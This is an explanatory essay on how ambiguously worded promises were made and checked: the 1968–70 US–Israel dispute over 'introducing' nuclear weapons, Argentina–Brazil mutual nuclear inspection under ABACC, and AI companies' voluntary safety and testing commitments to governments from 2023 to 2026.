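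Warnke had proposed four conditions in a memorandum that reached the defence secretary by 4 November. They included NPT membership, twice-yearly inspection of specified sites and full information on any nuclear weapons programme. When he gave Ambassador Rabin a draft on 5 November, Rabin asked whether the United States would refuse Israel the Phantoms without these conditions. Warnke said he would recommend that. According to the State Department record, Rabin replied haltingly that it would be a pity to put all these conditions on paper "just for 50 Phantoms".

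Three days later Rabin formally rejected them, saying Israel had not come to mortgage its sovereignty. He also objected to the word "inspect", which Israel had carefully avoided at Dimona, because a visitor was a guest, not an inspector. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. Rabin said the two countries already had an agreement on visits, and Warnke pointed out that it covered only Dimona, not the sites where Israel was producing missiles. The Israelis laughed nervously at this, according to the State Department.

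Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, which had Warnke's superior tell him to drop the proposed memorandum. At the next session, on 12 November, Warnke asked what the existing promise meant. He held that a country introduced nuclear weapons by physically possessing them. Rabin argued that a country had to test them and make their existence public, and that an untested device was not a usable weapon. Warnke objected that the United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

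Warnke told Cohen years later that he realised during this exchange that Israel already had the bomb. He had learned more by asking about one verb than the scientists had from years of visits to Dimona. A government without nuclear weapons would have had little reason to insist on a definition that allowed it to keep untested ones.

The negotiators gave up on a joint text and exchanged letters, so that neither side had to accept the other's terms. Rabin's letter of 22 November repeated the old assurance and promised not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke's reply, reproduced by Jewish Virtual Library, stated that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. Rabin worried that this might imply Israeli agreement and telephoned Warnke, who changed the last sentence of his reply.

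The sales contract allowed the United States to cancel in "unusual and compelling circumstances". Under the final letter, these would exist if Israel acted inconsistently with its policy as Rabin had stated it. But Rabin's letter did not define "introduce", so each government could apply the clause according to its own interpretation. Israel got the Phantoms and did not sign the treaty.

### What would have counted as a breach

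| What Israel might do | Breach under Warnke's definition? | Breach under Rabin's definition? | What it would take to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate plutonium without completing a weapon | No | No | Full access to Dimona |
| Keep complete but untested and secret weapons | Yes | No | Access to sites across Israel, or informants |
| Test a weapon and announce it | Yes | Yes | No inspection |

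The Dimona visits suited neither definition. Under Rabin's, any breach would be public, so nobody needed to visit Dimona to detect one. Under Warnke's, inspectors had to look for finished weapons, but Israel assembled its first devices elsewhere. Even Warnke's proposal to inspect specified sites twice a year would have worked only if the Americans had known which sites to specify. Argentina and Brazil later accepted a much fuller system of mutual inspection, but its rules defined what each country had to declare.

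The discovery of the separation plant by an American team would have exposed the cover story and ended much of the uncertainty in Washington. But it would not have shown that Israel had broken its promise under either definition, because Israel could still have said that it had not introduced nuclear weapons.

A promise can be partly checkable even when a word in it is undefined. Both men agreed that an announced test would break this one. They disagreed about secret, untested weapons. Inspectors could in principle have established whether Israel had any, but the two governments would still have disagreed about whether it had kept its promise.

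### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. In February Warnke warned the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, in *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East* (1969) that Israel might already have nuclear weapons or be very close, and proposed another sustained effort to stop it. In April Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the options.

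The Defense and State Departments disagreed about whether to pressure Israel. Defense thought that threatening to cut off conventional arms had about a 75% chance of producing assurances without a public confrontation. State feared that the threat would push Israel towards nuclear weapons. By mid-July Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. So when Richardson met Rabin on 29 July and asked for an assurance that "non-introduction" meant "non-possession", he had no serious threat to make, and Rabin did not give it.

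Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone on 26 September 1969. No record of their conversation has surfaced, so historians have to infer its content from later documents. Kissinger afterwards reminded Nixon that the president had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and undertake no test programme. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged, openly or by implication, that Israel already had the capability. That is informed speculation, but the word "visible" suggests that Nixon had adopted Rabin's definition.

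In October Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not become a nuclear power. Kissinger asked how a country could become one without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. In his formal reply, which Richardson recorded in *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), Rabin defined "introduction" as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". He noted that this followed the NPT's language.

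The new wording was as ambiguous as the old. Kissinger thought it roughly matched the NPT's promise not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. But the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Under that definition, a country could keep any number of untested bombs without being transformed into a nuclear-weapon state. Kissinger admitted to Nixon that he did not understand why Israel avoided the word "possess", but recommended accepting the answer because it would give the administration "a rationale for standing down".

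On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended the Dimona visits.

### Whether Washington preferred the ambiguity

These events can be read as a policy that both governments wanted, with hardly any misperception left by 1969. Ynetnews reports that Kissinger told Nixon on 19 July 1969 that it was "plain from the discussion" in 1968 that Israel thought its pledge allowed it to possess nuclear weapons. In the same memorandum, *Israeli Nuclear Program* (1969), he considered having the United States aim to keep Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact", and concluded that this might come very close to what Washington really wanted. The international consequences would begin only when the programme became public.

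Officials worried more about those consequences than about the weapons themselves. Kissinger warned in the memorandum, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb might lead the Soviet Union to supply nuclear weapons to Arab states. An ambiguous promise allowed Israel to deter its neighbours and gave Moscow less reason to respond. It also let Nixon avoid a fight with Israel's supporters in the United States.

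But Kissinger also wrote that the United States would "ideally" like to halt actual possession, and the memorandum listed objections to accepting a secret bomb: Washington would become complicit, with a record it could not defend, and Israel could let the world know about the bomb indirectly without breaking any pledge. Nixon and Kissinger preferred a hidden Israeli bomb to an open one or a public quarrel. The documents do not show that they preferred a hidden bomb to none at all, although Kissinger had told his staff that any country with major security problems would try to get a bomb and that Washington should not interfere.

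Not all of the American government shared the White House's preference. Just before Meir's visit, the State Department was still advising Nixon to insist that Israel not possess nuclear weapons, even though the department had written in its own background paper that Israel might very well have a bomb already. After the visit, the American ambassador to Israel and the official in charge of Middle East policy asked for the record of the meeting. Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen a record. In June 1970, an official on the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next visit to Dimona.

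### Misreading, deception and tacit agreement

Israeli officials deceived the AEC scientists who visited Dimona, lying to them and disguising the site to support the lies. The scientists were honestly mistaken, but a direct question could not have corrected them, because the people who knew the answer were prepared to lie.

The early dispute over "introduce" is harder to classify. Israel chose a vague formula and the United States accepted it, so it resembles the constructive ambiguity Britain and France used in 1912. But some American officials did not realise how much the formula allowed, and Israeli ministers sometimes encouraged the stricter reading. On 10 September 1968 Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, told Rusk that Israel had no nuclear weapons and repeated the pledge in the same conversation, as if the two meant the same thing. Under the definition Rabin gave two months later,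 Allon's statement could have been literally true, which would make it paltering.

After the exchange of letters in November 1968, neither negotiator could misunderstand the other. The two governments openly disagreed for ten months, until Nixon and Meir reached a tacit agreement that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop asking. Cohen and Burr find that Israel has kept closely to these terms, even at the worst point of the 1973 war, though they think the secrecy is hard to reconcile with democratic accountability in both countries.

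Third parties remained uninformed about Israel's nuclear program. In the mid-1960s, Johnson wanted to cite the visits to reassure President Nasser of Egypt that Dimona was peaceful. Eshkol objected because he wanted to keep Nasser guessing, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*. Had Johnson gone ahead, he would have unknowingly passed on a falsehood. By 1975, the State Department could no longer claim ignorance. When a congressman asked what it knew, officials declined to endorse the CIA's view that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, partly because a leak would have made the bomb an acknowledged fact.

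## Mutual nuclear inspection by Argentina and Brazil since 1991

Argentina and Brazil were rivals becoming partners when they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Each had grounds to fear that the other's civilian nuclear programme hid plans for a bomb. Their inspectors now make more than a hundred inspections a year, some unannounced, with far wider rights than the American visitors to Dimona had. Interviews with the people who negotiated the system suggest that much of the trust came before the inspections, so the case may be weaker evidence than it appears that verification can turn suspicion into trust.

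### The signals that caused alarm

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises that share, to about 4% for most power reactors and about 90% for most weapons. The same technology can do both, so an enrichment plant is weak evidence of its owner's intentions.

In the early 1980s both countries had military governments that said their nuclear programmes were peaceful. But neither had joined the NPT, and both claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", supposedly for engineering work such as digging canals. Because a nuclear device for digging a canal is physically a bomb, either government could have tested a bomb without breaking its word as it interpreted it.

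In November 1983, weeks before handing over power to the elected president Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's generals announced that the country could enrich uranium. They had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, outside international *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Brazil's armed forces were also running a secret nuclear programme without safeguards. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed deep shafts at an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. The next year President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium too.

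According to Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), US intelligence warned in a September 1982 estimate that if either Argentina or Brazil built a nuclear device, the other might rush to get its own weapon.

### From declaration to treaty

| Date | Step | What the other side could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1985 | Joint declaration at Foz do Iguaçu | Nothing |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | What the hosts chose to show |
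| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar | What the hosts chose to show |
| November 1990 | Agreement on a common accounting system | Lists of plants and material |
| July 1991 | Bilateral agreement, which creates ABACC | All declared material and plants |
| December 1991 | Four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The same, with the IAEA checking as well |

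At Foz do Iguaçu, Alfonsín and Sarney promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint working group. Argentine officials had already suggested mutual inspections, but Brazil wasn't ready for them. The declaration also did not settle whether peaceful nuclear explosions were allowed.

The presidents' visits to each other's enrichment plants were informative because each host showed a recently secret plant to a rival's president and technical staff, which would have been risky for a government hiding a weapons programme. The visits were still guided tours, and a president could not be expected to notice missing uranium. Each government had also told the other about its enrichment work shortly before announcing it to the public. This took little effort, and it meant that the neighbour did not learn about the plant from the newspapers and have to guess why it had not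 been told.

Scientists and diplomats did much of the work between summits. Nuclear officials from the two countries began exchanging technical information in the 1970s, before their governments signed a cooperation agreement in 1980. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* credits scientists with designing the inspections on a principle of "neighbour watching neighbour", and officials with carrying the idea through the two governments.

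In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft at Cachimbo. Two months later he and the Argentine president, Carlos Menem, agreed on the Common System of Accounting and Control, a single set of rules for recording and checking nuclear material in both countries. The bilateral agreement of 18 July 1991 made the system binding and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it.

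The agreement also settled what "peaceful" meant. It banned every nuclear explosive device, on the grounds that nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful one from a weapon. It allowed nuclear propulsion for submarines as a peaceful use. Argentina and Brazil thus stated in writing whether each of the two disputed cases was allowed, whereas Warnke and Rabin never agreed on what "introduce" meant. If an inspector had found a secret, untested device, it would have been a breach under any reading of the agreement.

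The four-party agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA came into force in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, several years after they had started inspecting each other.

### How inspectors check the material

An operator first declares how much nuclear material a plant holds, in what form and where, and describes the plant's design. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches the description, since an extra pipe could lead to an undeclared process. They then audit the accounts and measure the material.

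The central calculation is the *material balance*:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments and measured waste − closing inventory

The figures below, in kilograms of uranium-235, cover a year at an invented plant that makes reactor fuel. Only the 75 kg threshold is real.

| Entry | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Opening inventory | 1,500 |
| Received | + 2,000 |
| Shipped as fuel | − 1,990 |
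| Measured waste | − 10 |
| Closing inventory according to the books | 1,500 |
| Closing inventory as measured | 1,494 |
| Unaccounted for | 6 |

Six missing kilograms need not be alarming, because no plant's books balance perfectly. Scales are slightly off, and some uranium sticks to the insides of pipes. If the measurement errors in this plant's balance have a standard deviation of 5 kg, a discrepancy of at least 6 kg in either direction will occur by chance in nearly one year in four.

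Inspectors compare the discrepancy with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, that is 75 kg of uranium-235, which would still need further enrichment. If the operator removed that much in a year, the discrepancy would be about 15 times the standard deviation of 5 kg, far too large to be explained by random measurement error. If the operator instead removed 6 kg a year for 13 years, the total would be 78 kg. If the errors are independent from year to year, their standard deviation over 13 years is 5 × √13, or 18 kg, so the accumulated loss would be more than four standard deviations. A scale that always read slightly low could produce the same pattern, which is one reason inspectors bring their own instruments.

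An operator could instead falsify the closing inventory. Suppose the plant stores its 1,500 kg in 300 identical containers and the operator has secretly emptied 15 of them, removing 75 kg. Inspectors who measured 30 containers at random would have about a 20% chance of missing every empty one. If they measured 60, the chance would fall to about 3%. They don't have to open every container, as long as they choose which ones to open and the operator can't predict their choice.

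Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating this work. If a seal on a storeroom is intact and the camera recorded nobody going in, they can rely on the last count. If the seal is broken, they must count again, though the break doesn't prove that anyone took anything.

Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine ones. They mostly work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) presents this as a strength, because people who run such plants know what to look for. The arrangement could also make inspectors lenient, since the other country's inspectors will visit their own employers. But each country's inspectors have a national interest in catching the other cheating, and the IAEA inspects jointly with ABACC but reaches its own conclusions.

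### The inspections in numbers

| In 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| of which enrichment plants | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

These figures come from ABACC's latest annual report, which lists 76 facilities in its summary but 75 in its detailed table. Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up more than twice as much of the inspectors' time. One cause was the transfer of used fuel from the Angra 2 power station to dry storage, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September.

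Inspectors also made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and audited plant accounts 95 times. They relied on 1,265 seals and 80 cameras, 47 of which belonged to ABACC. For 2025, ABACC's website lists 75 facilities and 119 inspections.

In the annual report's opening message, ABACC's secretary writes that both countries complied with all the terms of the bilateral agreement. The executive summary words this main finding differently, stating that there was no evidence of noncompliance. The second wording is safer because inspectors can vouch only for what they were able to check.

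### Whether inspection created the trust

Argentina and Brazil had been cooperating on nuclear energy for over a decade before ABACC's first inspections in 1992, and their presidents had already toured each other's most sensitive plants. This does not fit well with the view that inspection produced the trust between them. If it had, the two governments should have been suspicious of each other until 1992 and more relaxed afterwards.

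The most direct evidence comes from a conference in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012. Spektor (2015), in *The origins of nuclear cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, describes it as a three-day collective interview with Brazilians and Argentines who had negotiated and implemented the cooperation. The organisers based the questions on newly declassified documents to check participants' memories against what they or their colleagues had written at the time.

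The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry that "never developed into a nuclear rivalry in the first place", contrary to the usual story of nuclear rivals who became partners. Leaders in each country had already decided that the other was not building a bomb. Spektor adds that some Brazilian officers wanted a weapons programme one day, but they never gained much influence. The navy, which won control of most of the nuclear programme, argued against a bomb and wanted reactors for submarines.

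On this account, inspection confirmed what leaders already believed. However, the Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, which introduces the published record of the same conference, says that Alfonsín and Sarney "took a leap of faith" amid three crises: the enrichment announcement, the Cachimbo shafts and a dispute over Brazil's Itaipu dam. A leap of faith implies some doubt, so perhaps the presidents thought a bomb unlikely but could not rule out that officers in the other country were working on one without their president's approval.

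The interviews may overstate how much the two sides trusted each other. People who negotiated a famous success have reason, 25 years later, to remember trusting each other all along, and officers who opposed the policy were less likely to be interviewed. The documents reduce this problem but don't remove it. The governments' conduct is better evidence. News of the Cachimbo shafts in August 1986 should have ended a fragile partnership, yet less than a year later Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu.

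Inspections can add less trust when governments already trust each other. In the invented Dimona figures, three clean reports from free inspections cut an official's estimate of the chance of a weapons programme from 50% to below 1%. An official who started at 5% would reach about 1% after one such report and learn little from the next two. Verification could therefore build trust between two suspicious governments, but Argentina and Brazil are a poor test of this because their leaders seem to have had little suspicion to begin with.

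Argentina and Brazil accepted mutual inspection partly to reassure other governments. Those governments had not been at the private meetings, and many of them restricted exports of nuclear technology to countries without full safeguards. Costa's dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008 describes a shift from building mutual confidence in the 1980s to building credibility in the 1990s. Inspection may have changed the minds of more officials in Washington and Vienna than in Buenos Aires or Brasília.

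Inspection also protects trust when leaders change. Alfonsín and Sarney had left office before ABACC existed, and neither could control what his successors intended, only what they had to declare. In 2024 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and Brazil's, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, were openly hostile to each other, yet ABACC carried out its whole inspection plan, so neither government had to rely on the other president's word. If neither suspected the other of wanting a bomb, the partnership might have survived their quarrel without inspections, but it would have depended on each new government deciding for itself that the other did not want one.

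### Hidden centrifuges and undeclared plants

Brazil enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders whose design it treats as secret. In 2004 it kept the centrifuges at its new commercial plant at Resende behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. After months of argument, the inspectors got a better view of the surrounding pipes and valves, but the centrifuges stayed covered.

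Without seeing the centrifuges, inspectors can still do a material balance by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. But they lose some assurance that nobody has added a hidden outlet or rearranged the machines to enrich uranium to a higher level. Unannounced visits and swabs for stray uranium particles help restore that assurance. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, with the navy's technology centre taking part (ABACC, 2025).

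A wider gap is that a material balance covers only declared material, and a country building a bomb in secret would not declare what it used. After discovering Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the IAEA developed the *Additional Protocol*, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared activity. South Korea has one, and according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, the IAEA has concluded every year since 2007 that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For countries without a protocol, the IAEA draws this conclusion only about declared material.

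Argentina and Brazil have resisted the protocol. Brazil told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that the protocol was voluntary and could not be a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor urges Argentina to conclude a protocol. Many South American countries object that states without nuclear weapons keep accepting new duties while the nuclear powers make little progress on disarmament (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Argentina and Brazil can also point to ABACC as a substitute. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, agreed to accept a regional system like theirs in place of the protocol for the time being when considering sales of enrichment technology.

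ABACC is only a partial substitute. Neighbours with long professional contacts may well hear rumours that an IAEA inspector would miss, but inspectors have no right to enter a building because of a rumour. Argentina and Brazil accept this gap largely because they trust each other, so verification still depends on trust in this respect.

### Fuel for a nuclear submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will test the system hardest. The 1991 agreement counts nuclear propulsion as peaceful, so the submarine itself does not breach it, but the fuel will be difficult to track. Nobody can measure how much uranium remains during the submarine's long periods at sea, and the navy considers some of the reactor technology secret. In The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi described the problem as making sure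 that the same amount of uranium returns to harbour as left it.

Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows a country to put naval reactor fuel under "special procedures". Brazil promises not to use the material for weapons while these procedures apply. The agreement leaves negotiators to settle when the procedures begin and end, and what inspectors may see in the meantime. If the procedures begin only when the navy loads the fuel, inspectors can follow it through the factory, but an earlier start would put more of its journey outside ordinary inspection.

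The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) traces the talks so far. Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted an arrangement and proposed one in May 2022, and the IAEA presented its own ideas that November. By November 2024 the parties had not reached an agreement, but they had made some practical progress on inspecting a prototype reactor that Brazil is building on land. Brazil had supplied updated design information, and in September 2024 inspectors tried out a procedure for checking the building without exposing secrets. Because ABACC takes part, Argentina has a role in checking a Brazilian naval project before the submarine is built.

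In November 2026 the Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Brazil was still negotiating and that no country had yet concluded an arrangement of this kind. Australia and South Korea also want nuclear-powered submarines, so Brazil's arrangement may become a model for theirs, or theirs for Brazil's. Brazil told the review conference that there should be no single model for everyone. The negotiators have about a decade to decide what would count as missing fuel. Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time* gives 2037 as the target for the first launch and predicts further delays if funding stays irregular.

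## Safety promises by AI companies to governments and the public, 2023–2026

Argentina and Brazil defined a breach in writing before their inspectors started work. When AI companies began making safety promises in 2023, they seldom did so, and no inspector had a right to check. Three of these promises led readers to expect more than anyone could later prove: the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House, the testing arrangement the British government announced at Bletchley Park, and Anthropic's pledge to pause work on a model if its safeguards were not ready.

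### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test the security of their AI systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Their other promises included sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft and reporting publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

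The full text promised outside testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Someone who read only the fact sheet would expect outsiders to test every system before its launch. Under the full text, a company could release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without outside testing and still keep its promise. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Neither version included a way to measure "overall more powerful".

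The promise on security was also weak, because it tied the standard to whatever each company already did. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the companies' promise to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business". A company with poor security for its other intellectual property could therefore keep this promise while protecting its weights just as poorly.

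### Scoring 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what the signatories had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

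The two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, about a quarter, compared with about half if both had guessed at random. Wang and colleagues consider the scorers to be in substantial agreement, but name the ambiguity of the commitments as a main source of the differences. If two careful readers with the same instructions disagree this often, a company and a government official will probably disagree more.

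The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
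| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing by attempted misuse ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's abstract and detailed results differ. The abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, while the detailed results give 23%, with 10 at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the abstract's count and full marks in the detailed results.

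A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may withhold information about its security to avoid helping thieves. If, for example, 70% of companies protected their weights well, 60% of these published nothing about it, and 90% of the careless companies also published nothing, a company that published nothing would still have a 61% chance of being careful. Its silence would therefore be weak evidence about its conduct.

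High scores can mislead too. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers.

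Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a program that pays outsiders to find flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Each company may have believed its own reading, since nobody had told it what evidence would be enough.

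The study is more useful for judging the promises than for ranking the companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. An outsider can check that such a memorandum exists, but no one can check a promise to "empower" a safety team in the same way, and the researchers had to devise their own standard for that indicator.

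### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Britain wanted its own officials to test models, and in June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to theirs, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). The "or" made the promise ambiguous, because early access suggests a date before release, whereas a government could have priority access to a model already on sale.

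In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement on testing, records that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models and acknowledged that tests should take place before and after deployment. No company promised to hand over a model, and the statement sets no date and names no model.

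The statement also gave each government a role in making sure outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies present were American, so on a strict reading the US government had a better claim than the British government to test their models. The United States was also setting up its own AI safety institute.

The government's public account was much stronger than the chair's statement. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" and said "we will work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before their release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. A week later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the government told the Commons that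 it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", though nothing in the chair's statement went as far as describing the testing as government-led.

On 8 November, MPs asked Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, whether developers had agreed to give full access to their models (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He replied that anyone who read the statement would see that "they agree to provide access" for testing extreme risks before deployment. The statement contains no such agreement. In his next answer, Clifford said that the arrangement was not binding and that, in theory, the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

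Clifford may have been thinking of more than the published text. He told the MPs that officials were negotiating detailed access agreements with the three companies from Sunak's June announcement. These would let testers work without the company recording their questions, and would give them the model in the same form the public would get. If customers could retrain a model, for example, testers should be able to as well, though he was not asking for the weights. Such agreements could have contained a firm promise of access before release, but they were private, so neither Parliament nor the public could hold anyone to them.

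The press mostly followed the government's account. Axios' headline, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), presented a shared recognition as a commitment. Lawyers did much the same in Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, which said government officials "will" examine the companies' models. Oman Observer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* was more careful and described an agreement on a principle.

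The companies had little reason to correct any of this. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was "excited" to see the new institute and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither promised access or objected to Sunak's description earlier in the release. They may have agreed with it, or thought it rude to quibble that day. Either way, British officials could interpret their silence as agreement.

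### The dispute of 2024

The questions the drafters had left out came up within three months. In February 2024 China Daily relayed a Financial Times report that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests. The words used at Bletchley could have been accepted both by a government that thought they meant "holding" models for inspection and by a company that thought they meant a quick look.

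On 17 April 2024, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons technology committee, asked whether the AI Safety Institute had received access to the next models, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement, but she would not name them because the information was commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). Clark could not tell from her answer whether the institute had tested every important new model or only one.

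In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* referred to reports that the institute had had trouble getting access to future models, which would be "if accurate, a major concern". The committee had not established that anyone had refused access. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, dropped some of this hedging and stated as fact that the institute had been unable to test some models and that the developers had contravened the summit agreement.

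Clark now described the Bletchley outcome as an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, and Wired-Gov reported his call for the next government to name any developer that did not. But to name a company fairly, the government would have had to show that the company had made a promise, and the published text would not have been enough to prove it.

Official language meanwhile became softer. The UK AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". In a statement about the next summit, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, the government said they had "agreed to the principle that states have a role in testing". Both descriptions fit the chair's statement much better than Sunak's speech did. No minister seems to have announced that the earlier reading was wrong.

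Most MPs and journalists probably made the mistake honestly, because they relied on the prime minister's summary. The officials who had the text itself are harder to excuse. They may have used the strong wording to encourage companies, hoping that a company publicly praised for promising access would find it awkward to refuse. This could have worked quite well while everyone was friendly, but it left the government with a weak case once a company hesitated.

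### Seoul, Gemini and the testing that followed

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, held in Seoul. Some had also signed the White House commitments, and the new signatories included Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to Wang and colleagues, the commitments covered managing risks, being accountable for safe development, and being open enough with outsiders. The signatories also said they would publish their own safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

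The deadline was an improvement because anyone could check on the day whether a company had published a framework. Checking whether the company was following it, or had been open "enough", was much harder.

In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, without details of its safety testing. In August the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, complaining that this set "a dangerous precedent" and asking Google to clarify its commitment. Google DeepMind had not given the UK institute the model before release. A spokesperson replied that the company did share it with the institute. Both statements can be true if Google shared the model after release, but in that case the reply left out the important fact that the institute had not received it beforehand.

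The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, which nobody had defined clearly enough to settle it. Members of the public who can open an experimental version of the model in a browser would consider it released, but a company may see it as a stage of testing, with the full report due when the finished product goes on sale. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports campaigners' worry that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through "a novel way to release new models".

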